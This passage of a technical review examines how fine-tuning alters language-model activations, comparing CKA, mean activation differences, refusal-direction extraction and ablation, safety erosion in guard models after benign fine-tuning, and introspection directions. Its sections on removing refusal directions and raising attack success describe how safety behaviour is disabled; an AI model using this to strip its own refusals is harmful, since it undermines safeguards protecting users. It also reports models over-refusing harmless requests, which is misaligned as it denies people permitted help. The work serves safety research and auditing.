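An answer counted only if the model put it in a box, so the jump from 0.63 per cent probably includes learning to use the required format. A similarity measure should still detect such a large change in the model's output. But at the first layer the added vector is the only difference between the two models, so every centred measure gives a perfect similarity score on the same text, and the scores can fall only from the second layer on.

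In their follow-up study, Sinii and colleagues trained a vector at only the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so every centred measure between the base and trained models is exactly 1 at every layer on the same text. They then removed the vector and appended the word "To" to each prompt, which raised the base model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

Vectors at most other layers also helped. Several single vectors matched the full set, which has one vector per layer, when the models always chose the most likely token, but none did when the models sampled their answers at random. The shifts from these earlier vectors become less uniform in later layers, where their cosine with the average shift falls from at least 0.8 to as low as about 0.3. If the shifts are about equally long, centring removes at least 64 per cent of their squared size when the cosine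 is at least 0.8 (0.8²), but only about 9 per cent when it is 0.3. The effects of a shift should therefore be easier to find in later layers, though what remains after centring may still be too small to lower CKA.

#### Wider tests of trained vectors

*Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to five models of up to 14 billion parameters, and to science, code and instruction following as well as maths. The researchers first trained a teacher model with reinforcement learning, then froze the base model and trained fixed vectors that made it imitate the teacher. One vector per layer recovered over 85 per cent of the teacher's gain on most tasks.

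Fixed vectors worked much less well with teachers that were not trained with reinforcement learning, and they worked poorly in layers near the output. Letting a vector's strength vary from token to token improved the results in those late layers, while a constant version with the same number of parameters did not. Some useful corrections therefore depend on the input, and centring does not remove them.

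CKA may still miss them because they lie mostly outside the base model's top principal components. Only 1 to 2 per cent of the trained vectors' squared length fell within the top tenth of those components, compared with 10 per cent for a random direction. Cai and colleagues also measured how the activations changed during ordinary reinforcement learning, token by token and without centring. While training was stable, the share of this change that fell within the top components stayed well below 10 per cent. In runs that later collapsed, the share became erratic and rose before performance visibly declined.

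This second measurement is more relevant to *PRISM* because it concerns full training rather than added vectors. If successful reinforcement learning mainly changes low-variance directions, a CKA near 1 is expected and is little evidence of how much behaviour has changed. The link between the two studies is an inference, because Cai and colleagues did not compute CKA and *PRISM* did not measure whether its changes lay in low-variance directions.

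#### Whether ordinary training produces such a shift

The vector experiments prove that a constant shift can produce most of the gain from reinforcement learning, but not that ordinary training works this way. The LoRA experiments of Wang and colleagues come closer to showing this. Surprisingly, adding a vector to every input was enough even for backdoors, where a model should change its behaviour only when a trigger appears.

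*Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) provides contrary evidence. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with a rank-1 LoRA, which adds a single direction at each weight matrix it modifies, with a strength that depends on the input. This recovered 73 to 90 per cent of the performance of full fine-tuning. But when they added the learned directions as fixed vectors, they needed more than 50 times the normal activation size to see much effect, and the results were inconclusive. The variation in strength therefore seems to matter in that model.

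*PRISM* reports no average differences between its models' activations, so its scores fit either account.

### Looking at the mean difference

Checking for a constant shift takes one subtraction. With *n* prompts, and activations x_i in the base model and y_i in the fine-tuned one, the mean difference is

$$m=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (y_i-x_i),$$

and the total change splits exactly into two parts:

$$\|Y-X\|_F^2 = n\,\|m\|^2 + \|H(Y-X)\|_F^2,$$

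where H does the centring. The part with *m* is the constant shift that centred measures discard. Dividing it by the total gives the share of the change that those measures cannot register. In the three-unit model from the first section, shifting every prompt by −5 along the refusal direction gives m = (0, −3, −4). The total change is 100, and all of it is constant.

The subtraction makes sense only if the two models use the same coordinates. The follow-up by Sinii and colleagues gives some evidence on this by moving trained vectors between related models. When vectors trained in a base model were inserted into its instruction-tuned version, they produced 94 per cent of the gain from that version's own vectors for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 74 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and 55 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. Vectors from the maths version of Qwen2.5-7B made the instruction-tuned version worse. Instruction tuning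 thus seems to preserve the coordinates fairly well, but they are less reliable between two models that have specialised in different ways.

#### Reading the training topic in 33 models

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* shows how much information the mean difference can hold. The researchers examined 33 models with known, narrow training. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give harmful advice, six had learned to play a word-guessing game, and one had learned to like cats from number sequences alone. For each model, they averaged the middle-layer activation differences at each of the first five tokens of unrelated web text.

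To interpret the average, they inserted it into a special prompt and looked at which words the model then predicted. For the cat model, these included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". They also added the average to the fine-tuned model's activations and read what the model wrote.

An agent based on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each model had learned. Using these activation results and five questions to the models, it identified the broad training objective for 91 per cent of them. With the activation results alone, it identified 82 per cent. An agent that could ask 50 questions but saw no activation results identified only 39 per cent.

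The shift also affected the models' behaviour. When the researchers replaced each fine-tuned model's component along the mean difference with the base model's, all three models they tested got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data. Two of the three got better at predicting ordinary text, which fits the researchers' view that the shift is a form of overfitting.

Mixing ordinary web text into the training data mostly removed the trace. Adding just one web sample for every ten fine-tuning samples weakened it considerably, and with equal amounts the agent no longer reliably identified even the broad objective. Llama 3.2 1B also learned the false facts less well, so its weaker trace partly reflects weaker learning. The other two models kept more of what they had learned while the trace faded. Broad chat training left little or no readable trace in any case.

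A clear trace is therefore strong evidence of a change, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that nothing changed, especially if the model was trained on varied data. The study did not compute CKA, so it does not show how often a readable mean difference occurs alongside a near-perfect similarity score.

### Counter-evidence from guard models

By contrast, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) conclude in *When Safety Geometry Collapses* that relational measures such as CKA track safety better than displacement, the distance that activations move. They studied three guard models, which screen requests before they reach another model. They fine-tuned the models on 2,000 harmless instructions, with and without a penalty designed to protect safety-related directions.

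The table shows their results at the last layer. Drift is the average distance moved within a set of safety-related directions. The Fisher score divides the distance between the average harmful and harmless prompts by the spread within the two groups.

| Guard model | Version | Refused | Drift | Fisher score | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | original | 85% | 0 | 0.68 | 1 |
| | fine-tuned | 0% | 48.6 | 0 | 0 |
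| | with penalty | 75% | 30.4 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| LlamaGuard | original | 5% | 0 | 0.62 | 1 |
| | fine-tuned | 15% | 46.0 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| | with penalty | 25% | 38.0 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| WildGuard | original | 35% | 0 | 0.97 | 1 |
| | fine-tuned | 5% | 17.2 | 1.01 | 0.83 |
| | with penalty | 20% | 17.2 | 1.08 | 0.86 |

Nearly all the support for their conclusion comes from Granite Guardian. With the penalty, its activations still moved a long way, but CKA was 0.98 and the model kept most of its refusals. Without the penalty, CKA was 0 and the model refused nothing, but all of its outputs were off-topic or incoherent, so a researcher could notice the collapse without a similarity measure. The distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts was also exactly 0, which suggests that the model had the same activations for every prompt or that the calculation had failed.

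WildGuard is a better test, and CKA does poorly on it. Fine-tuning cut WildGuard's refusals from 35 to 5 per cent, with a CKA of 0.83. LlamaGuard had the same CKA after fine-tuning, but its refusals rose from 5 to 15 per cent. CKA shows that both models changed, but not whether refusals fell or rose. WildGuard's Fisher score also rose slightly as its refusals fell.

Hossain and colleagues point instead to the distance between WildGuard's average activations for harmful and harmless inputs, which fell from 11.03 to 7.94. But judging by the Fisher score, the spread within the groups shrank by about the same proportion. So most of the fall looks like an overall shrinking of the activations, which CKA ignores by design.

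The behavioural figures are also unreliable because they come from only 20 harmful prompts. WildGuard went from seven refusals to one, and LlamaGuard from one to three. The keyword search used to identify refusals classed 90 per cent of the original LlamaGuard's answers as neither refusing nor complying. A larger test of WildGuard on four benchmarks measured how often harmful requests got through. The rate was 9.2 per cent for the original model, 17.1 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.6 per cent after fine-tuning with the penalty. The first fine-tuned version was thus less safe than the original and the second was safer, yet their CKA scores were similar, at 0.83 and 0.86.

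The choice of prompts probably helped CKA in this study. Half of the probe prompts were harmful and half harmless, so the difference between the groups makes up a large part of the variance. Based on the distances and Fisher scores, that part could be up to about a third for the original Granite Guardian and nearly half for WildGuard. *PRISM*'s encyclopedia articles and maths problems contain no such contrast, so its near-perfect scores provide almost no information about refusal.

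The study's case against displacement is also narrower than it sounds. Hossain and colleagues measured drift only by its length, so movement towards refusal counts the same as movement away from it. The mean difference also includes direction, but they did not test it.

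## Testing directly for a changed refusal direction

A researcher who already knows which behaviour matters can find its direction in each model and compare the two directions, instead of scoring a whole layer. This takes five steps.

1. Run the same harmful and harmless prompts through both models, and compute the difference in means for each model at the same layer and token position.
2. Repeat this on resampled prompts to see how much each direction varies by chance.
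3. Compare the two directions by cosine and length, without rotating either model's activations.
4. Check how well each direction separates new harmful prompts from new harmless ones.
5. Intervene along each direction in both models, and count how the refusals change.

### Extracting and comparing the directions

Step 1 should group prompts by type, not by what each model refused. After scrambling, the invented three-unit model refuses a harmless German request and answers a harmful one. If prompts are grouped by the model's refusals, the new direction has a cosine of 0.97 with the old one and nearly the same length, so the comparison misses the damage. If they are grouped by type, the length drops from 5 to 0.8.

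Some refusal directions are much less stable than others. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, resampled the 256 prompt pairs behind their refusal directions. The resulting cosines stayed above 0.9 almost everywhere, but fell to 0.7–0.8 in the early and middle layers of their fine-tuned Qwen3-8B models. In those layers, a cosine of 0.75 between two models' refusal directions could be sampling error.

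Using the same prompts for both models creates the opposite problem. Quirks of those prompts push both directions the same way, which raises the cosine. Splitting the prompts into two halves avoids this, and also allows the standard correction for sampling error:

$$\cos_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{\cos(r_{X,1},\,r_{Y,2})}{\sqrt{\cos(r_{X,1},\,r_{X,2})\;\cos(r_{Y,1},\,r_{Y,2})}}.$$

Here X and Y are the base and fine-tuned models, and 1 and 2 are the halves of the prompts, so r_{X,1} is the base model's direction from the first half. If the two directions from each model have a cosine of 0.8 and the cosine between directions from different models is 0.6, the corrected value is 0.75.

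A permutation test can show whether the remaining difference is due to chance. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares two types of refusal by randomly exchanging their labels within matched sets of prompts and recomputing the cosine each time. The same test works with the labels "base" and "fine-tuned". But almost any fine-tuning moves a direction slightly, so with enough prompts the test will nearly always detect a difference, even one too small to matter.

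Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value. In Llama and Qwen chat models, *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) found cosines below 0.05 between random directions and the refusal direction. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore far above chance, but it may still have no bearing on behaviour. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 between directions in Qwen-3.5 9B that had no effect on the model's behaviour.

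Step 3 omits any rotation because the two models share coordinates, and a fitted rotation could turn a moved refusal direction back to its old position and hide the change. Models with different architectures do need a fitted map, but the result can be misleading. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that, after mapping, even a random direction from one model could have a cosine of 0.515 with the other model's refusal direction.

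Separation in step 4 is easy to overstate. With two groups of 112 random vectors and 4,096 independent units, the difference in means would separate those groups almost perfectly but be useless on new data. Real activations have fewer effective dimensions, but a direction should still be tested on different prompts from those used to extract it.

The interventions in step 5 need controls too. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares each direction with three controls of the same length: a random direction, a perpendicular one and one from the wrong layer or model. It counts an effect as specific only if every control produces less than half of that effect. The researcher should also check that the model still works. When Nguyen, Dras and Naseem pushed a supervised version of Llama-3.1-8B towards refusal, its accuracy on general-knowledge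 questions fell from 35.5 per cent to zero.

The choice of layer also affects the result, so a direction that fails at one layer may work at another. In the Gemma-2-9B model trained on reasoning about safety, pushing towards refusal cut the attack success rate by 18.8 percentage points in the layers where the direction was longest, but by only 5.8 points in the layers where swapping activations between prompts had the largest causal effect.

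### What each outcome means

The table shows the results of applying the procedure to the five small changes in the invented model, with movement split into two cases. As before, the model refuses if the coordinate along the original direction exceeds 2.5. For the change that adds a new direction, the later layers subtract the new coordinate before making this comparison. The last two columns show how many of the two harmless prompts the fine-tuned model refuses after the researcher adds a direction at its full length.

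| Change | Cosine | Length | Average shift along old direction | Refused, own direction added | Refused, base model's direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Scrambled | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Amplified, here doubled | 1 | 10 | +2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Moved, later layers unchanged | 0 | 5 | −2.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Moved, later layers adjusted | 0 | 5 | −2.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Newly added for some prompts | 0.86 | 5.8 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
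| Constant shift, here −5 | 1 | 5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

The cosine is 1 for three of the changes. Length distinguishes scrambling and amplification. In real data, scrambling would also ruin the separation between the two groups, and it would usually lower the cosine because sampling error would dominate the small difference that remains.

The cosine, length and separation tests don't detect a constant shift, even though the model no longer refuses anything. The shift appears only in the average displacement along the old direction and in the intervention, where adding either direction is not enough to restore refusals. Adding twice the length would restore them.

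Researchers can tell the two kinds of movement apart only by intervening. If the later layers have not adjusted, the base model's direction still works and the fine-tuned model's own direction has no effect. If they have adjusted, the reverse is true.

The cosine for a newly added direction depends on the share of harmful prompts that activate it. In the table, half do. If only one in fifty did, the cosine would be 0.9997. Averages can't reveal such a rare trigger, so the individual prompts whose activations changed most are worth checking.

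### Moving the direction from a pretrained model to its chat version

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the transfer test on pretrained models and their chat versions. They extracted each direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. They then tested 100 new prompts of each kind, adding the direction for the harmless prompts and removing it for the harmful ones. They counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I can't". The table gives the share of prompts that each chat model refused.

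| Chat model | Test | No intervention | Own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-it | harmless, added | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| | harmful, removed | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | harmless, added | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| | harmful, removed | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B-chat | harmless, added | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| | harmful, removed | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.13 |

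In Gemma and Llama, the chat models' own directions control refusal, while the base models' directions hardly affect it. This is consistent with the refusal direction having moved and the later layers having adjusted.

A second direction, which separates true statements from false ones, serves as a control. In the Llama chat model, the base model's truth direction changed judgements about cities as effectively as the chat model's own, with scores of 0.90 and 0.88 on a scale where 1 is a complete reversal. Post-training therefore did not rearrange the model's internal coordinates in general.

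Du and colleagues conclude that the base model's refusal direction does not transfer in Qwen either, but their figures only partly support this. Removing that direction cut refusals of harmful prompts from 0.85 to 0.13, nearly as much as removing the chat model's own direction. Only the addition test gave a clearly weaker result. They added each direction at its original length, whereas removal depends only on where a direction points. The results would therefore fit two Qwen directions that point roughly the same way, with the base model's being shorter. In that case, the directions would differ mostly in length rather than in where they point. Adding both at equal length would show whether this is the explanation.

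The very low cosine they found between the Llama directions is also hard to interpret, because part of the difference may come from reading different tokens. They chose the most effective token position for each model separately, which was the fourth from the end for the base model and the last for the chat model. The Gemma result is easier to interpret because both directions come from the same layer and position.

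Du and colleagues also tested a version of Llama with supervised fine-tuning only. Adding the base model's direction made it refuse 85 per cent of harmless prompts, compared with 59 per cent for the base model. They suggest that this version may simply refuse more readily. Adding a random direction of the same length would test whether almost any direction has this effect.

The supervised version's direction worked much better in the chat model than the base model's did. Adding it raised refusals of harmless prompts to 0.98, and removing it cut refusals of harmful ones to 0.36. Different developers trained the supervised version and the chat model separately from the same base model, a pretrained Llama, although Du and colleagues treat the supervised version as an intermediate stage. Post-training apparently produced similar refusal directions in both, which the base model largely lacked.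 The base model refused only 21 per cent of the harmful prompts.

### Does a preserved direction mean preserved refusals?

In their September 2026 study, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem trained the base models of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways: plain supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning about safety, and ORPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They then computed the cosines between the refusal directions at each layer. In all three model families, every method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's, and each method produced a different direction. The directions from plain supervised fine-tuning and ORPO were closer to each other than to the one from fine-tuning on reasoning.

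Models with fairly similar refusal directions still behaved differently. In Gemma's late layers, the cosine between the supervised and ORPO directions fell only from 0.8 to 0.72, yet 31 per cent of attacks from the StrongREJECT benchmark succeeded against the supervised model and none against the ORPO model. Both had moved away from the base model, against which 72 per cent of attacks succeeded. ORPO used a different selection of training prompts, so the training method may not explain the whole gap.

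Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested whether similarity to the original refusal direction tracks harmful compliance. The original models were already chat assistants. Besides training on tasks alone, they tried three ways of protecting refusals with 500 extra examples: supervised training on safe answers, distillation (training the model to reproduce the original model's output scores) and a combination of the two. Compliance in the table is the share of 240 harmful requests that received a harmful answer. The last column shows the share of refusals that disappeared when the researchers removed the model's current refusal direction.

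| Model | Training | Cosine with original | Compliance | Refusals lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | original | 1 | 52.1% | 42% |
| | tasks only | 0.737 | 69.6% | −29% |
| | tasks and safe answers | 0.718 | 1.0% | 19% |
| | tasks and distillation | 0.976 | 46.7% | 32% |
| | all three | 0.960 | 7.1% | 30% |
| Llama-3-8B | original | 1 | 5.8% | 69% |
| | tasks only | 0.891 | 38.3% | 65% |
| | tasks and safe answers | 0.827 | 1.2% | 6% |
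| | tasks and distillation | 0.995 | 4.9% | 71% |
| | all three | 0.992 | 1.4% | 54% |

The cosine did not reliably show whether or how behaviour had changed. In Mistral, a cosine of about 0.72 to 0.74 occurred with both the highest and the lowest compliance. With all three kinds of training, the cosine was 0.960, yet compliance fell from 52.1 to 7.1 per cent. Low compliance was not purely an improvement, because the Mistral model trained on safe answers also refused 66.4 per cent of harmless requests that sounded suspicious, up from 13.0 per cent.

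After training on safe answers, Llama's new direction still separated the harmful from the harmless prompts used to extract it. But removing it ended only 6 per cent of refusals, and the result was almost the same with three training seeds. The interventions therefore showed, as the cosines could not, that the model mostly refused by some other route. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested only one layer and 60 prompts, so that route could be a different direction, the same kind of direction at another layer, or several directions together.

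The −29 per cent for Mistral means that refusals rose after the removal. Mistral refused only 15 per cent of the 60 prompts before the removal, or about nine, so a few changed answers produce a large percentage change. The figure varied across three seeds by more than its average.

### One refusal direction or several

The main dispute is whether refusal has a single direction. The strongest evidence that it does is Arditi and colleagues' original result in 13 chat models. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* that this result holds for only part of what models refuse. They extracted directions for 11 categories, including harmful requests, requests with missing information, tasks beyond the model's abilities, and questions that treat the model as a person.

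In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarities between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Safety-related categories formed one cluster, and requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities formed another. Removing the main safety direction left 30 to 50 per cent of refusals in the non-safety categories intact.

Other results point to a shared component. Adding almost any of the 11 directions made the models refuse nearly every prompt, including harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusal, such as a moral objection, a legal warning or a statement that the model has no body. Removing a direction extracted from a mixture of all 11 categories ended 70 to 87 per cent of refusals on a pooled test in three models, while removing most single-category directions ended fewer than 20 per cent.

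The typical cosines between the 11 directions are weak evidence of a common mechanism, because most of the directions are computed by subtracting the same average over harmless prompts. If the averages for two refusal categories and the harmless group were unrelated vectors of equal length, this shared term alone would give the two directions a cosine of 0.5. The steering results are also less informative at strengths where a model refuses nearly every prompt, because any differences between the directions' effects have disappeared.

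Single directions may have had a weak effect partly because of how Joad and colleagues extracted them. They used 32 prompts per group, and removing the main safety direction in Gemma-2-9B-it ended only 1.8 per cent of refusals on the pooled test. Du and colleagues used 128 prompts per group in the same model, and removing their direction ended every refusal in their test. Unlike Joad and colleagues, they tested only harmful requests. The two results are easiest to reconcile if one direction accounts for most refusals of openly harmful requests, while other refusals partly depend on additional directions.

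Refusals of harmless requests may take even more directions to describe. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that activations for these refusals needed substantially more principal components to reach 80 per cent of their variance than activations for refusals of harmful requests. More varied topics could explain some of the difference, but a single direction is still a poor test for this kind of change.

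#### Comparing several directions at once

Extracting a separate direction for each relevant category of refusal, with a different set of harmless prompts for each, addresses this objection. Comparing every base-model direction with every fine-tuned one gives a table of cosines. The diagonal shows whether each category kept its direction, and the other entries show whether categories have merged or swapped directions.

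A single summary number is also available. Let the columns of B₀ be *k* perpendicular unit vectors that span the base model's refusal directions, and let B_t be the same for the fine-tuned model. *RefusalGuard* defines the drift between the two subspaces as

$$\mathrm{Drift}(B_0,B_t)=1-\frac{1}{k}\,\|B_0^\top B_t\|_*.$$

The nuclear norm adds up the cosines of the angles between the subspaces, so drift is 0 if they coincide and 1 if they are perpendicular. With one direction, drift is 1 minus the absolute value of the cosine. With two, drift is 0.5 if one stays the same and the other is replaced by a perpendicular direction outside the old subspace. Drift does not measure any rearrangement within the subspace. It would be 0 if two categories swapped axes, so the table of cosines is worth keeping.

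*RefusalGuard* pairs this with an anchored comparison, which keeps the base model's directions fixed and projects the fine-tuned model's activations onto them. The paper uses the length of the projection, but signed coordinates are safer. In the invented model, the constant shift moves a harmless prompt further away from refusal, from −0.2 to −5.2 along the refusal direction. The length of its projection grows from 0.2 to 5.2, which wrongly suggests that the prompt has become more strongly associated with refusal.

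Both comparisons showed damage when the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten harmful examples. Activations for harmful prompts projected less strongly onto the old directions, and the refusal subspace drifted as attacks became more successful.

### When later layers override the signal

The second main objection is that a refusal direction can remain while later layers stop using it. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this after fine-tuning on harmless data. They trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct until no attack from the HEx-PHI benchmark succeeded, then fine-tuned all the weights on only 100 ordinary instructions. The attack success rate rose from 0 to 85.7 per cent in one Llama version, and to 59.6 per cent in another that had been trained on far more safety data.

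To see where the refusals were lost, they applied the model's final output step to the activations after each layer. This technique, known as the logit lens, shows which words the model would favour if it stopped there. They compared typical openings of refusals, R, with typical openings of compliant answers, C:

$$m_\ell=\max_{t\in R} z_\ell(t)-\max_{t\in C} z_\ell(t),$$

where z_ℓ(t) is the score of token *t* after layer ℓ. A positive margin favours refusal. Before the fine-tuning, the margin became positive near the output. Afterwards, the scores for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the scores for compliant words rose earlier and went higher, so the margin never became positive.

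Guo and colleagues also replaced the fine-tuned model's activations at the first position of the answer with those of the safer model, one layer at a time. Replacing the last layer's activations restored 96.9 per cent of the original margin, and they conclude that the last layer is the main cause of the change. That doesn't follow, because only the output step comes after the last layer, so replacing its activations restores nearly all of the original output wherever the damage occurred. The smaller effects at earlier layers are more informative, because they suggest that later computation in the fine-tuned model, or information from other tokens, undoes much of the correction.

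Training on ten safety examples also brought the attack success rate back to 0, which is easier to explain if much of the safety mechanism had survived. Starting each answer with an apology cut the rate from 85.7 to 34.9 per cent without further training, but this is weaker evidence, because almost any model would tend to follow an apology with a refusal.

These results show that refusal words remained detectable, but Guo and colleagues did not extract a refusal direction by difference in means. Their account also differs from that of *RefusalGuard*, in which the directions themselves moved. The training data may explain the difference, since one study used harmless instructions and the other used harmful examples. Taking both measurements on the same fine-tuned models would show whether both kinds of damage occur together.

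#### Following refusal to the output

Later layers can override a refusal signal, so the researcher should repeat the comparison of directions across layers and record the margin at the output. If the direction, its length and the coordinates along it are stable in the middle layers but the margin falls, later processing has probably changed. The researcher can check this further by copying the base model's activations into the fine-tuned model at a middle layer. If this restores refusals, the important change is earlier in the model. If it doesn't, the cause is either the later layers or the token positions that weren't copied, and copying all positions of the prompt can show which.

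In models that reason before answering, it also matters where in the text the refusal signal is measured. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a trained probe to follow this signal through the reasoning of several models. In those that performed poorly on safety tests, the signal was about as strong as in safer models for most of the reasoning. It then dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer, so a measurement taken midway through the reasoning would have missed the drop.

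The margin at the first generated token can mislead in the opposite way. *First Token Matters* (2026) found that the deep layers of reasoning models favour openings such as "Okay" and "Alright" for harmful requests, whether or not the model goes on to refuse. For these models, the margin is more informative at the end of the reasoning.

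## Testing directly for a new self-report direction

Most researchers would agree on which requests are harmful and which are harmless, so a refusal direction is fairly easy to extract. There is no agreed set of prompts to contrast with questions about the model itself. "Do you get bored?" and "Do teenagers get bored?" differ in subject, but the first also prompts the model to speak as an assistant and may trigger a trained denial. Grouping prompts by their answers is no easier, because "I feel curious" and "I'm just a language model" are both statements about the speaker, and a base model may answer as an invented person.

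Different contrasts also give different directions. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) extracted two directions in each of three chat models, one for disclaimers of inner experience and one for claims of it. The cosines between the two were 0.17 to 0.44, so they were not opposites, and suppressing disclaimers mostly left claims of experience unchanged. A researcher therefore has to decide which kind of statement to study before looking for its direction.

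### What the chat template contributes

Chat models normally receive text in a template with markers that separate the user's message from the reply. Maczan compared eight base models with their chat versions on ten prompts that invite self-description, such as a request to describe the computation behind the answer. A language model judged the answers.

| Share of answers | Base model, plain text | Chat model, plain text | Chat model, template |
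|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaim experience or abilities | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Claim feelings or experience | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |

With the format held constant, claims of experience became almost three times as common after post-training. Comparing the first column with the last suggests that they became rarer, but those columns also differ in format. Similarity measures require both models to process the same tokens, so the base models also need to be tested with the template, which Maczan did not do.

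Steering reproduced the template's effect. Maczan took the difference in mean activations between text with and without a disclaimer, doubled it, and added it at a middle layer while the model wrote. Without the template, this raised Gemma 2 9B's disclaimer rate from 52 to 75 per cent, the same rate as with the template. Llama and Qwen also reached or passed their template rates.

The evidence is weaker for Qwen. With the template, subtracting the disclaimer direction lowered its disclaimer rate by 10 percentage points, but subtracting a random direction of the same length lowered it by 25. Maczan also averaged each condition's activations and found that the average for chat models without the template lay 38 per cent of the way from the base models' average to the average for chat models with it. Maczan acknowledges that the line between those last two averages reflects every difference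 between them, including much that is unrelated to disclaimers.

Roleplay is another confound. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, instructed seven models to focus on their own focusing. The models then claimed experience in 66 to 100 per cent of trials, though Berg and colleagues do not treat these claims as direct evidence of consciousness. In Llama 3.3 70B, suppressing features associated with deception and roleplay made such claims more common, and amplifying those features made them less common. So when two models are compared, a direction that changes self-reports may be a direction for playing a character.

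### Detecting injected concepts at each training stage

A self-report is easier to assess when the researcher controls the state it describes. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) adds a vector for a concept such as "bread" to the residual stream and asks the model whether it detects an injected thought. The ability to detect injections counts as present only if "yes" answers are more frequent in these trials than in trials without an injection.

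The base version of Gemma 3 27B answered yes in about 40 per cent of trials with an injection and 42 per cent of trials without one. The chat version answered yes in only 10.8 per cent of injected trials at one of the strengths tested, but never without an injection. Without the control trials, the base model would look more introspective, although only the chat model's answers distinguished the two kinds of trial.

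OLMo 3.1 32B has published checkpoints from successive training stages, so the researchers could see when the ability appeared. It was absent after supervised fine-tuning and present after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The researchers then repeated parts of the training with LoRA. The table gives the detection rate minus the false alarm rate.

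| Training | Difference, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, published checkpoint | −11.5 |
| DPO after that, published checkpoint | +9.8 |
| DPO after that, repeated with LoRA | +14.4 |
| More supervised training, on the preferred answers only | −13.5 |
| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |
| DPO directly on the base model | +8.4 |

Removing any one subject area from the preference data left the ability intact, so the contrast between answers seems to matter more than their content. Training that isn't about self-reports can therefore produce a new capacity for self-report. To find when that capacity appeared, comparing adjacent checkpoints works much better than comparing the base model with the finished assistant.

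Refusal affects this test too. Erasing the refusal direction in the Gemma chat model raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and false alarms from 0 to 7.3 per cent. If fine-tuning makes a model refuse less, the model might therefore seem to have gained introspection. A low cosine between the new self-report direction and the refusal direction doesn't rule this out. The main axis of variation among the 500 concept vectors almost matched the difference between detected and undetected concepts, yet its cosine with the refusal direction was only −0.09.

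*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also reports that training a single added vector raised detection by 75 percentage points on new concepts, with no increase in false alarms. Centred similarity measures would miss this constant shift at the point where the vector is added.

However, no single direction explains detection. When the researchers took concepts that the model usually detected and replaced their component along the detected-minus-undetected direction with that of an undetected concept, detection fell from 66.1 to 39.0 per cent. Replacing everything except that component lowered detection almost as much, to 44.4 per cent. Comparing one direction per model could therefore miss half of such a mechanism.

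### What a direction does and does not imply

A direction that makes a model say it is afraid shows only that the direction influences the statement. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) sets four conditions for calling a report introspective:

- It describes the internal state correctly.
- It depends causally on that state, so changing the state would change the report.
- The model does not infer the state from its own earlier output.
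- The report comes from a representation of the state, not from a direct translation of the state into words.

The last condition matters for injected concepts, because adding a "bread" vector makes the word "bread" more likely whether or not the model has recognised anything. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises a similar problem for models that predict their own behaviour. A model could compute the answer it would give and then describe it.

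#### A direction for self-examination

In *When Models Examine Themselves*, Dadfar (2026) extracted an "introspection direction" from a single word, "glint". Llama 3.1 8B wrote the word while examining its own processing and while describing sunrise over a lake. Activations on the word had a cosine similarity of about 0.96 within each context, but only 0.53 between them. The direction, which is the difference between the two contexts' mean activations, separated 20 new introspective prompts from 20 others by 4.27 standard deviations. Its cosine with the refusal direction was 0.063.

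This shows that the direction generalises beyond one word, but not that it represents self-examination. The two contexts differ in topic, style and the sense of "glint", and the new prompts have the same flaw because they compare questions about the model with questions such as what happens when water freezes. Prompts about another person's thoughts would be a better control. Dadfar also took the direction from the last layer but added it at layer 2, where the same vector may play a different role. Steering increased introspective vocabulary by 0.59 standard deviations, while telling the model in the prompt that it had no inner life reduced it by about twice as much.

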